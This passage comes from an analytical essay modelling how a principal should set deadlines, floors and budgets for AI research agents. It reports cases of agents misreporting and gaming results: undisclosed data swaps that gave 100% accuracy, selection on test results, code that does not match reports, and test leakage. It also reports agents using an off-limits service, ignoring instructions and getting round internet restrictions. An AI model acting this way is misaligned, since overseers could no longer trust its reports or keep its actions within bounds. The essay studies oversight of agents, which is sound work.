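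If the agent runs ten times as many tests without making any more real discoveries, the false-success rate rises to 0.2 a day, and the total rate on a good project rises to 0.28. Each success should then extend the deadline by only ln(1.4) / 0.08 = 4.2 days. If the principal doesn't know about the extra tests and still grants 20.1 days per success, the deadline on a bad project moves four days later, on average, for every day worked, and fewer than 1% of bad projects ever reach it. To correct for this, she has to know how many tests the agent ran or require tests that stay valid when the agent looks at the results repeatedly.

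An agent can also raise the rate of false successes without trying to deceive anyone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a classification task invented to avoid overlap with the systems' training data. Both systems run several candidate experiments and use internal scores to choose which to develop or report. Researchers normally make such choices using training and validation data and keep a separate test set for the final evaluation.

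Luo and colleagues gave each system's scoring step sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in 200 trials. Afterward, that candidate had the best test result, and the system chose it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A system that selects on test results will tend to report lucky results, even if it calculates each one correctly.

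In another experiment, Luo and colleagues corrupted enough of the data's labels that an honest test should show no more than 80% or 70% accuracy. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or generated its own, and three of these runs reported 100% accuracy. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change of data.

The experiments found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering metrics. But Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended on which of two equally suitable options the instructions listed first. It reported only the first metric in all 20 runs with one order, and both metrics in 17 of 20 runs with the other. These systems used older language models, so the rates may not apply to current agents, but any system that lets test results influence its choice of experiment has the same weakness.

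### How often agents' findings fail checks

A larger audit, *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined all 188 research projects released by the developers of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to find better-performing AI models. The audit could not verify 92 projects, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. It found at least one mismatch between the report and the code in 28 of the other 96. In ten projects, the algorithm differed substantially from its description, and in seven, test data or answers leaked into training or tuning.

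Only 33 of the 96 projects reproduced their reported figures, and only 25 of those had code that matched the report. A principal who only reran the code would have accepted eight projects with a serious discrepancy. In one case, the report credited an improvement to one method of adding information to the data, but the code used another.

These figures do not measure the share of findings that are false. Some reproductions failed for mundane reasons, such as a model file that turned out to be a web page. A project can also pass both checks despite a badly designed experiment.

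A reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for four kinds of flaw in AI-generated projects, using sets in which half the projects had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is close to guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. The researchers inserted some of the flaws by hand, so naturally occurring ones may be harder or easier to find.

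We can use the same results to calculate how much a pass from the reviewer should change a principal's belief. With the paper alone, the reviewer passed 56% of the sound projects and 53% of the flawed ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a project is free of the flaw by only 1.05. With logs and code, the reviewer passed 70% of the sound projects and 22% of the flawed ones, so a pass multiplies those odds by 3.2. If the principal initially gives a project a 50% chance of being free of the flaw, a pass raises that to 51% with the paper alone and to 76% with logs and code.

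Automated reviewers can also be too suspicious. Shen and colleagues adapted Luo and colleagues' method to search for mismatches between reports and code. The adapted method flagged all 28 projects with a mismatch, but also 66 of the 68 without one. Shen and colleagues' own system, ReAgent, found 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68. If the principal stopped every flagged project, the choice of reviewer would determine whether many good ones continued.

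Many systems don't release the records that a reviewer needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a finding was new. A company that runs its own agents can keep all these records, so it should be able to audit the agents more thoroughly than an outside reader could.

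Even with a reliable audit, the principal would not know how long to extend a deadline. An audit estimates the share of claimed successes that come from good projects, but the correct extension depends on how much a success changes the odds that a project is good. Suppose that 70% of claimed successes come from good projects. If half of all projects were good when the successes arrived, a success has raised the odds from 1 to 2.3. If only one in ten was good, it has raised them from 0.11 to 2.3. With λ₁ at 0.1 a day, the correct extension is about 15 days in the first case and 32 in the second. To find out which case applies, the principal has to follow projects that produced no success as well as those that did.

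### Proofs, fixed metrics and open questions

False successes can arise more easily in some kinds of task than in others. Ding and colleagues rank domains by how reliably results can be checked, from formal proof at the top to a model's own opinion at the bottom. The table adapts this ranking to the deadline problem.

| Task | What confirms a success | How a false success can still arise |
|---|---|---|
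| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | The formal statement differs from the intended question |
| Higher score on a fixed metric | A rerun of the evaluation | Leaked test data or selection among many attempts |
| Laboratory experiment | A physical measurement | A mistaken interpretation of the measurement |
| Open research question | Judgement by experts | Weak evidence, selective reporting or a conclusion that does not follow |

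A fixed metric offers weaker protection than a formal proof because the program only confirms the score, and a method may score well without working. Physical experiments can mislead too. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, though later scrutiny cast doubt on whether it had identified them correctly. They also mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work.

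Developers have sometimes measured success on open questions by whether a conference or workshop accepted the resulting paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why acceptance is weak evidence. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, which raises the rate of false successes just as running many statistical tests does.

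Kirgis and colleagues used a more demanding check. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the original authors to review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They said the agents had chosen data and experiments in an unprincipled way and drawn conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers.

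The agents also produced false failures. They proposed directions close to the original authors', then rejected these hypotheses using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Guo's model does not include false failures. A principal who accepts an agent's claim to have disproved a hypothesis may abandon a good project long before the deadline, so she has to check reported failures as well as successes.

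The agents received useful warnings during the runs. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in dozens of rounds the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction. A principal who read only the final papers would have missed this record, which was better evidence about the projects than the papers' own claims.

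## When the agent's bias is unknown or changes

The 29.3-day deadline is calculated for a principal in Guo's model who knows that the agent's benefit-cost ratio is twice her own, so she only has to guard against the agent working for too long. The operator of an AI agent usually knows neither the size of the bias nor its direction. The direction matters more, because an agent that gives up too early needs a minimum budget, which a deadline does not provide.

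### Do research agents stop too early or too late?

The most detailed evidence comes from the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations. In these, agents attempted the research questions of unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the attempts. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

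The original authors helped choose budgets large enough for a substantive answer. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for processors, and a deadline of five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any moment, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

The personality agent spent just over a third of the $3,000 and the alarm agent about 40%. Both used nearly all of their time, so the low spending may not reflect a bias toward stopping. The personality agent declared its project complete seven hours before the original deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The alarm agent finished with three and a half hours left.

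The early part of the runs is more informative. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It tested the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after about five hours. The alarm agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents committed early despite a kind of floor that Kirgis and colleagues had added after seeing the same tendency in pilot runs. An agent could not start writing its paper for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient.

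Dropping an approach early is a mistake only if the approach was promising. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, which suggests that some deserved more work. But Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, confirmed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent was probably right to drop them, but it had made too few attempts to conclude that no working signal exists.

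Once the agents settled on a direction, they stuck with it too long, despite objections from their AI reviewers. They could have started over with subagents that had no information about the failing approach, but they rarely did. Because the task required a paper, the runs don't show whether the agents would have given up if allowed to.

Some other agents have stopped well before their time limit, according to the leaderboard for PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours and one H100 processor to improve small language models. The leaderboard lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 twice each, once running on their own and once with a person telling them to continue whenever they stopped early.

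The evidence that some agents persist too long is less direct. On PostTrainBench, the older GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept going from about the second hour to the seventh while its training attempts repeatedly produced garbled output. It then generated training data with a service that it had earlier noted was off limits. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, and nearly 100 hours went unused. However, the software around the model restarted it whenever it stopped with money left, so this run can't show when it would have stopped by itself.

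Many other tests have the same limitation. Jaffe and Sherburn end a run only when processor time or wall-clock time runs out, and Epoch AI's models could not stop early either. These tests measure how well an agent uses a budget, but not how much of it the agent would choose to use.

The direction of the bias may therefore depend on what the principal counts as a project. If each hypothesis is a project with its own budget, the agents in the shadow evaluations stopped some projects too early, but if the whole paper is the project, they continued after their own reviewers gave them good reason to start again. A single limit on the whole run doesn't correct either mistake.

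### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the principal sets the 29.3-day deadline and the agent's ratio turns out not to be twice hers. The table shows her expected gain for ratios from a tenth of hers to ten times hers, again as a share of the resource's return in safe use. Every limit applies only until the agent's first success.

| Agent's ratio divided by the principal's | No limits | Deadline on day 29.3 | Deadline on day 24.0 | At least 18.7 days, at most 29.3 | Exactly 24.0 days |
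|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 1/4 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| 1/2 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 31.9% | 35.3% | 35.8% | 35.3% | 35.8% |

If the agent is biased toward continuing, misjudging the size of the bias does little harm with any reasonable deadline. An agent with ten times the principal's ratio would use all 29.3 days on every project, and the principal would lose less than half a percentage point compared with the best rule for that agent. Without a deadline, she would lose about four points.

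For ratios of four or more, the best rule is the 24.0-day deadline, which every agent without a success uses in full. To set it, the principal needs to know λ, r, her own ratio and the average θ, but not the agent's ratio.

The same deadline is safe if the agent's bias toward continuing is weaker. An agent that stops before day 24 still stops later than the principal would like, but closer to her preferred day than the deadline is. Her gain is therefore at least 35.8% for every agent biased toward continuing. If the ratio may be four or higher, no other rule can guarantee her more.

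A deadline does little to help a principal whose agent is biased toward stopping. An agent with half her ratio wants to stop 6.9 days before she would. The 29.3-day deadline affects the agent only if it starts with a belief above 77%, as about 5% of types do. For those types, the deadline stops the agent up to 1.6 days sooner, although the principal wanted it to continue longer. At a quarter of her ratio, even the most optimistic agent stops by day 24, so neither deadline has any effect.

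The principal needs a floor instead. She can find the best one with the same reasoning as for the deadline, except that the floor affects the agents with low θ:

odds(m) / odds(θ_floor) = η_agent / η_principal

Here θ_floor is the type that would choose to stop exactly at the floor, and m is the average of all types below it. If the agent's ratio is half the principal's, θ_floor is 0.54 and the floor is 18.7 days. Agents with types below 0.54 have to work longer than they want, and the rest stop when they choose. The floor raises the principal's gain from 35.5% to 36.2%. If the agent's ratio is a quarter of the principal's or less, the best floor is 24.0 days and affects every type.

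When there are no limits, an agent too reluctant to experiment does more harm than one too eager. An agent with ten times the principal's ratio leaves her about 5 percentage points worse off than an unbiased agent would, but one with a tenth of her ratio leaves her 20 points worse off. With the reluctant agent, 46% of types never start. Each good project among them would have kept yielding successes indefinitely, while discounting limits the waste from a bad project. The difference would be smaller for a task that yields only one success.

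A strong bias toward stopping can arise even when the agent values successes as the principal does. Zhong's *Dynamic Delegation* models a long-lived principal who relies on a series of agents that each work for one period. The principal wants more experimentation than the agents do because she benefits from what one agent's work teaches the next. In the running example, an agent that shares the principal's ratio of 1 but ignores the future would stop at a belief of 50% instead of 8.3%. It would behave like a patient agent with one eleventh of the principal's ratio, and her gain would fall to 15.0%. An AI agent that counts only what it can deliver within its session could have a similar bias.

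### Rules for an unknown bias

A principal who doesn't know the direction of the bias can require every project to run until it succeeds or reaches 24 days. This makes the agent's preferences irrelevant and gives her 35.8%. She can instead let the agent choose when to stop between the 18.7-day floor and the 29.3-day deadline. This gives her more than 35.8% if the agent's ratio is between half and twice hers, and at least 35.1% if the bias is extreme. Both rules depend on a floor, which is harder to enforce than a deadline because an agent can use up the minimum time without doing useful work.

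The principal could also try to learn the agent's bias. *Incentives, Information, and Dynamic Games* (Li, 2022) extends the single-decision problem to two periods, and the agent observes a new number in each. The agent either wants the action to equal the number, as the principal does, or wants it to be higher by a fixed amount B. Only the agent knows which, but the principal sees both the number and the action after each period.

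In the last period, the principal sets a cap that depends on the probability p that the agent is biased. If all numbers are equally likely, Li's payoffs imply a best cap of

1 − B√p

When B is 0.1, the cap is 0.9 if the agent is certainly biased and 0.95 if there is a one-in-four chance that it is. The principal can therefore set a cap before she knows whether the agent is biased. She can choose a value between the caps for a biased and an unbiased agent, and lower it as her suspicion grows.

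In the first period, a biased agent has a reason to hide its bias, because it will get more freedom later if the principal thinks it is unbiased. It does this by choosing a low action, which hurts it more when the number is high. More freedom makes the agent more tempted to choose the action it wants, and so more likely to reveal its bias. When the bias is small and all numbers are equally likely, Li finds that a principal who can set only a cap does best to allow enough freedom to learn the bias for certain. At the same level of suspicion, the principal allows more freedom in the first period than in the second. Li compares this with venture capitalists, who tend to take more control of a company over time even though they become less uncertain about it.

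For research agents, this would mean giving a new AI model a generous budget on projects where some waste is acceptable, and observing when it stops. But Li's principal learns after each period which action was right, whereas an unsuccessful research project doesn't reveal how promising it was at the start. A single run is therefore weak evidence about the bias, though repeated runs can provide more. The agent's incentives may also differ. An AI model that doesn't value future budgets has no reason to hide its bias, so a trial would reveal it more easily, but one that does value them may behave well only during the trial. Li also considers only a possible bias toward higher actions, so a principal who follows Li's analysis literally would not test for early stopping.

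Knowing the agent's bias may not help the principal much in a one-time decision. Li describes a result by Tanner (2018) that a principal does better with a single rule for biased and unbiased agents than with a menu designed to reveal which type each agent is. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about a public study that tells both parties how far their interests differ. A principal who can commit to a rule should commission such a study only if the conflict may be large, and the study should then identify when the conflict is large.

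In Jain and Roy's setting, a cap deals well with small conflicts. The principal's loss from a conflict of size b is b² − 4b³/3, for b up to one half. Suppose the conflict is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2. If neither the principal nor the expert knows which, both act on the average of 0.15 and her loss is 0.0180. If the study reveals the conflict, her average loss rises to 0.0190, ignoring any other use she has for the information. This can happen only because the expert would otherwise act on the average too. An AI agent whose bias comes from its training acts on its actual bias, so information about that bias should not harm the principal in this way.

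The running example still supports the practical part of Jain and Roy's conclusion. A principal who uses the 24-day deadline gains only 0.2 percentage points from learning that the agent's ratio is 2 and moving the deadline to day 29.3. She gains almost six points if she instead learns that the ratio is a quarter of hers and replaces the deadline with a floor. She should therefore design her first test of a new agent to detect early stopping.

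Giving the agent several projects at once can also limit the harm from an unknown bias. According to Li, Frankel (2014) identifies conditions under which the rule with the best worst-case result makes every type of agent act as if it shared the principal's preferences. A shared budget applies a similar idea. Suppose an agent has two projects that can run side by side, one with a 30% chance of being good and the other with a 70% chance, and the principal doesn't know which is which. She would stop the 30% project after 15.5 days and the 70% project after 32.5, for a total of 48 days, while an agent with twice her ratio would choose 22.4 and 39.4 days.

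If she lets this agent divide 48 days between the two projects in advance, it will choose about 17.9 and 30.1. Even an agent that cared only about successes and ignored the cost would choose 20.1 and 27.8. The agent still gives too much time to the weaker project, but it can do so only by taking time from the stronger one. The cap on total days therefore limits the effect of an unknown bias toward continuing. An agent biased toward stopping would leave some of the days unused unless the principal required it to use all 48.

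### How stable is the bias?

A measured bias is useful only if it applies to the next run. The evidence so far suggests that an agent's stopping behaviour changes with its settings, instructions, task and model version.

Kirgis and colleagues first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on both questions with its extended reasoning switched off, and those agents returned papers within a few days. Agents running the same model with extra-high reasoning worked until close to the deadline. A company that measured the bias at one setting and then changed the setting to save money could therefore have the wrong deadline.

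The reprompted entries on PostTrainBench show that a person can keep an agent working by telling it to continue each time it stops. General instructions given at the start seem less reliable. In the shadow evaluations, agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore but later ignored them, and they did not spend their remaining budgets when encouraged to. A message sent when the agent stops may work better than a rule given many hours earlier, but no experiment here compared the two on the same task.

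The size of an announced budget may affect the agent's behaviour. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a feature that suggests a budget to a model for completing a task. If the suggested budget is too small, the model may take shortcuts or refuse. In Guo's model, a tighter deadline only shortens the run. If a tighter deadline also makes an AI agent give up sooner or lower its standards, the principal can't measure the agent's bias under one budget and use the result to calculate another budget.

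Refusals are an extreme case of stopping early, since the agent does no work on the project. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks and worked on the other seven. An average over those seven would not have predicted the refusals.

New model versions add to the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that how efficiently the best models use experimental computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a margin of error from 1.7 to five months. This is a measure of skill, not bias, but a more skilled agent succeeds sooner on good projects and can make progress on projects that were hopeless for its predecessor. λ and the distribution of θ therefore change, in addition to any change in bias, and a record of when last year's model stopped may be of little use for judging this year's.

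A new model version could stop the rule from working without the principal noticing. Suppose she uses the 29.3-day deadline, and the provider replaces a model that has twice her ratio with one that has half. An agent that starts at 46% would now stop after 15.4 days, nearly two weeks earlier than before. The deadline would still be in place, and she might mistake the lower spending in the usage records for greater efficiency.

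Unlike Guo's principal, a developer that trains its own agents can try to choose their bias. In the example, an agent with the principal's own ratio and no limits would give her 36.8%, the same as if she knew θ and decided for herself. The cutoff rule gives her 36.2% with the original agent. Retraining is therefore worth more than improving the deadline, provided it produces the intended ratio and doesn't make the agent worse at research.

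Training is unlikely to hit the intended ratio exactly, and a ratio that is too low hurts the principal more than one that is too high. Without limits, she loses 2.4 percentage points if the agent ends up with four times her ratio, but 6.8 if it ends up with a quarter. She can recover about half of the first loss with a deadline, but recovering any of the second requires a floor. A developer that is unsure what ratio training will produce should therefore aim for an agent that works slightly too long.

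A company that trains its own agent would also have to check what the training changed. Optimism and bias have the same effect on stopping times, so training that makes an agent work longer may have raised its estimate of a project's chances instead of the value it puts on success. Its reports would then become too optimistic. Companies that rent a model can change its instructions and limits, but the provider usually decides how the next version is trained.

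## Whether the principal can keep to the rule

A principal who sets a limit on the first day has to apply it weeks later, when she knows more about the project and the agent. Guo calls a rule time-consistent if the principal would choose it again at every later point that can arise under it. The cutoff rule has this property when the agent is biased toward continuing, so it works without a binding promise, but the best rule for an agent biased toward stopping lacks it. An operator who doesn't know which way an AI agent is biased therefore doesn't know whether she needs to bind herself to the rule.

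### Why the deadline needs no promise

In the running example, the agent's benefit-cost ratio is twice the principal's, and the deadline is day 29.3. The principal wants to stop once the probability that the project is good falls to 8.3%. The first three rows of the table show what she would think at different points in a run without a success. The last row is for an agent whose ratio is half hers.

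| What happens | What she learns about the agent's θ | Probability that the project is good | What she would now choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is still working on day 20 | At least 0.25 | 13.0% | Continue |
| The agent gives up on day 22.4 | 0.30 | 4.3% | Stop |
| The deadline arrives on day 29.3 | At least 0.46 | 8.3% | Stop |
| An agent with half her ratio gives up on day 25.5 | 0.70 | 15.4% | Continue until day 32.5 |

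An agent that gives up before the deadline has already worked longer than the principal wanted. If an agent stops on day 22.4, she learns that it started at 30%, and she would have ended such a project on day 15.5. She may regret the extra week, but she has no reason to restart the project.

At the deadline, the principal faces a mixture of projects that she can't tell apart. A project that started with an 80% chance of being good still has an 18% chance, and she would gladly continue it. One that started at 46% is down to 4.3%. The average chance across the mixture is 8.3%, which is her own cutoff.

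A later deadline would not help her. If she moved it to day 35.0, agents that started between 46% and 60% would drop out before then. The rest would have started at 70% on average, and she would want to stop them on day 32.5. Guo defines the cutoff type so that every later deadline is also too late for the agents that remain.

After 20 days without a success, she has no reason to bring the deadline forward either. A deadline affects only agents that are still working without a success when it arrives, and she already weighed those cases when she chose day 29.3.

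The 24.0-day deadline is safer when she doesn't know how strongly the agent is biased toward continuing, but it is less stable. Suppose she learns during the run that the agent's ratio is twice hers. A project still running on day 24.0 then has a 10.6% chance of being good, so she will want to extend the deadline to day 29.3. Extending it does no harm, because she would have set that deadline if she had known the ratio from the start.

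A choice between two budgets is harder to sustain. In the earlier example with two types, 30% and 70%, the principal offered 15.5 or 32.5 days. This works only if an agent that takes the larger budget has to use all of it. Otherwise, an agent at 30% could take the larger budget and stop on day 22.4, as it prefers. The principal would then know that the project was poor, because an agent at 70% would never stop so soon, and she would not want to make the agent continue another ten days. An agent that expects her to give in will take the larger budget, so she needs to make a binding promise that whoever takes it must use all of it.

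These arguments also assume that an agent stops because it has become pessimistic about the project, but AI agents may stop for other reasons. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents in their shadow evaluations were poor at judging how much they could still do in a few hours. If an agent stops on day 20 for a reason unrelated to the project, the principal's estimate stays at 13.0%, and she would want the work to continue. If she doesn't know why it stopped, restarting is worthwhile if the chance that the reason was unrelated exceeds about 46%.

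### Why a floor does need one

Hörner and Skrzypacz show why the direction of the bias matters by turning their single-decision example into a timing problem. The number between 0 and 1 that only the agent knows is now the right time to act. The principal can always wait longer, but she can't act at a time that has already passed.

Suppose the agent prefers to act 0.1 later than the right moment. If, at 0.6, it tells the principal to act, she can work out that the right moment was 0.5. That moment has passed, so she acts at once. If she has heard nothing by 0.9, the right moment lies between 0.8 and 1, and 0.9 is her best guess, so she acts then. She follows the best rule without having promised to. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because she could instead expect the agent's messages to be meaningless and ignore them.

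If the agent instead prefers to act 0.1 too early, it would want the principal to act at 0.5 when the right moment is 0.6. But if she could infer the right moment from its advice, she would wait until 0.6, so the agent has no reason to be that precise. At best, its advice can tell her whether the right moment is before or after 0.7, and she then acts at 0.35 or 0.85 respectively. Her average squared error is 0.031. If she could commit to following the agent's advice except when it meant acting before 0.1, and to acting at 0.1 in those cases, the error would be 0.0087, the same as with the agent that prefers delay.

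The corresponding rule for a research project is the 18.7-day floor for an agent with half the principal's ratio. When agents leave as soon as the floor allows, the principal is content to stop their projects, because the chance that these are good has fallen from an average of 37% at the start to 8.3% by day 18.7.

The principal has a reason to break the rule when agents leave later. An agent that started at 70% wants to stop on day 25.5, when the chance is still 15.4%. When it stops, she learns that the project is worth another 6.9 days to her. Making the agent continue would gain her the equivalent of about two and a half days of the resource's ordinary return. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that Guo also concludes that the best rule for an agent biased toward early action is not time-consistent.

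An agent that expects the principal to add 6.9 days to whatever date it picks will stop on day 18.6 to get the 25.5 days it wants. If she allows for this and adds more, it will stop even earlier, and she will be able to infer less and less about the project from its stopping date.

She can still ignore the agent's wishes and run every project for exactly 24.0 days unless it succeeds. She needs no promise to do this, because she would want to stop on day 24.0 anyway if she had learned nothing about θ. Her expected gain is 35.8% of the resource's return in safe use, compared with 36.2% under the floor. Being able to bind herself therefore adds at most 0.4 percentage points in this example.

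### A waived floor and an extended deadline

The shadow evaluations had both a minimum exploration time and a deadline, and neither held. The minimum was 48 hours, which a subagent could waive, and both agents still committed to a direction early. Even the alarm agent, which kept exploring into the second day, settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

A minimum amount of exploration, set to keep an agent from settling too early, has to hold even when the agent thinks it has explored enough. A subagent of the same agent may well share that view, so the subagent is a poor choice to decide whether to waive the minimum.

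A waiver can still be sensible if the reviewer doesn't share the agent's bias and knows something the principal didn't know when she set the floor. Another subagent in the same runs might have been a more suitable reviewer. It saw only the finished paper, judged it as a conference referee would, and never recommended acceptance. However, both papers were poor, so we can't tell from these runs whether it would have recognised a good one.

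The researchers extended the deadline for a different reason, which was to learn the best that the agents could achieve. Near the end of the original 120 hours, each agent submitted a draft, reported that its own review had come out as a weak reject, and described what it would do with more time. The researchers then granted another 24 hours. The alarm agent had already concluded its work and had 63 minutes left when the extension came.

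The personality agent used the extra time for a nine-hour test of a new method on three processors. The test failed, and the agent recorded the negative result and finished. The alarm agent's final draft received another weak reject from its own review. Kirgis and colleagues think that even more time would have produced longer papers with the same central weaknesses.

The extension was reasonable for researchers trying to measure an upper limit. A principal who wants to use her resources well should be more careful with such requests. An agent can write a list of next steps with almost no effort, and every agent seeking more time has a reason to write one, however likely the project is to succeed.

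Regular extensions could also reduce the principal's gain. If the principal in the running example always adds 20% to the 29.3-day deadline, an agent that expects this has about 35 days. She loses almost nothing if the agent has twice her ratio, but if it has ten times her ratio, her gain falls from 35.3% to about 34%. If she keeps extending, her gain falls toward the 31.9% she would get with no deadline.

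An agent may also hold back work if it expects the principal to become less demanding. *Art of Waiting* considers a principal who can't commit in advance to which projects she will accept, and an agent who can make proposals over several rounds. If the agent proposes nothing acceptable, the principal may infer that no acceptable project is feasible. She then has a reason to settle for less, which gives the agent a reason to wait. A research agent could do the same by delivering a weak result late, when the principal has little time left to ask for a better one. Nothing in the shadow evaluations suggests that the agents did this.

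### Reopening and restoring a run

A better model can justify reopening a project that the principal was right to stop. Suppose a new model costs the same per day but produces successes on good projects twice as fast. The principal's ratio rises from 1 to 3, because a good project now returns four times what she gives up instead of twice. Her cutoff belief falls from 8.3% to 1.6%. A project that she stopped at the deadline is now worth running for another 8.7 days, and one that the agent gave up voluntarily is worth running for another 5.3.

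This doesn't contradict Guo's result, which takes the success rate and both ratios as fixed, but it makes stopping less final than in the model. Kirgis and colleagues already plan follow-up experiments with newer models on a larger set of papers. If efficiency doubles about every three months, as Jaffe and Sherburn estimate, a principal may even want to stop before the cutoff. Near the cutoff, another day of work is worth very little to her, and a later model may do the same search for half the cost.

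The principal has to be careful about which projects she reopens. Suppose she plans to reopen only those that reached the deadline, because their agents still had hope. An agent that started at 40% would normally stop on day 26.9. To qualify, it has to work another 2.4 days, and it loses only about a quarter of a day's ordinary return by doing so. If the faster model is available at once, the reopened run is worth more than six days' return to the agent.

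If every agent reasoned this way, none would give up early, and the principal's gain from the original runs would fall from 36.2% to 35.3%. Reaching the deadline would also stop being a good sign. Projects that reached it would have a 5.1% chance of being good instead of 8.3%, so she would reopen them with too much confidence. She can avoid this by considering every stopped project for reopening, including those that agents chose to give up. This is also in her interest, since the faster model makes those projects worth more work too.

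Reopening a project with the same model is harder to justify. If the original limit was right and nothing has changed, the principal has no reason to continue. But she may have set the limit too low, as Epoch AI perhaps did for the three Erdős conjectures that Astra solved only in the second round.

An AI agent's stopped run is also easy to resume. A human team may take other jobs when a project ends, but an operator can save an agent's files and records and restart it from there. In the shadow evaluations, a software fault repeatedly crashed the agents' sessions, so Kirgis and colleagues had the system start a new session and direct the agent back to its project files with a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run. The agent lost some of its working memory at each restart, but the researchers don't think this affected the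 results much.

Easy restarts do little harm with an agent biased toward continuing, as long as the principal follows her own interest. They cause more trouble with an agent biased toward stopping, because she can restart it whenever she regrets that it stopped. If the agent learns that she will do this, it may stop sooner, as in the earlier example, or use up the remaining time without doing useful work.

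### Limits in instructions and limits in software

Even if a principal is willing to keep to her rule, her agent may not follow it. In the shadow evaluations, both final papers exceeded the length limits that the instructions set for the paper and the abstract. Each agent also had one paid credit for an outside review tool and was told to use it, but only one did. Kirgis and colleagues attribute such lapses partly to agents compressing their records during a long run, which can make earlier instructions less effective.

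Meng and colleagues build their limits into the software instead. Their RSIGym platform issues a key for each run, with a budget and permissions attached, and a separate authorisation service checks the key before every request. The operator can also withdraw a whole service or fix individual settings, for example to prevent the agent from training models at all. The platform keeps its own record of the work, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

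Some agents have broken limits their operators set, so a cap enforced by software is safer than one written in a prompt. But a software cap covers only the resources that the software controls. Meng and colleagues charge the agent for training and testing other models but bill its own thinking separately, so the cap doesn't limit the cost of that thinking.

A spending cap also can't make an agent continue. Across five tasks with a combined allowance of $2,500, the six agents that Meng and colleagues compared spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of the money. It isn't clear that they stopped too soon. When the researchers repeated four runs with $1,000 instead of $500, three scores rose, two of them only slightly, and one fell. Each score comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

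Software can enforce a floor by restarting the agent whenever it stops with time and money left, as in the repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the restarts continue until the budget runs out, the agent is no longer free to stop, and the principal no longer learns anything from when it tries to stop.

Even a strictly enforced limit binds only the agent. Whoever controls the authorisation service can raise the budget at any time, and whoever runs the restart loop can switch it off. This hardly matters for a deadline set for an agent biased toward continuing, because the principal has no reason to change the deadline. With a floor or a choice between two budgets, she may have to give control of the settings to someone who won't change them at her request, such as a separate budget office.

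AI developers have also promised to stop their own work under certain conditions, with mixed results in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in the summer, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it announced another pause after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These commitments are different because they limit the developer itself rather than an agent working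 for it. Guo's principal keeps to the deadline because stopping is in her own interest. A promise to pause matters most when the developer would rather continue, for example because a competitor is catching up, and it then has an interest in breaking the promise.

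## When the agent can be copied

Guo's model has a single agent, but an operator can run many copies of an AI agent at once. Copying speeds up the search and makes lucky results more common. It also lets the principal measure the agent in a way she could not with a human team.

### Why the cap has to cover all copies

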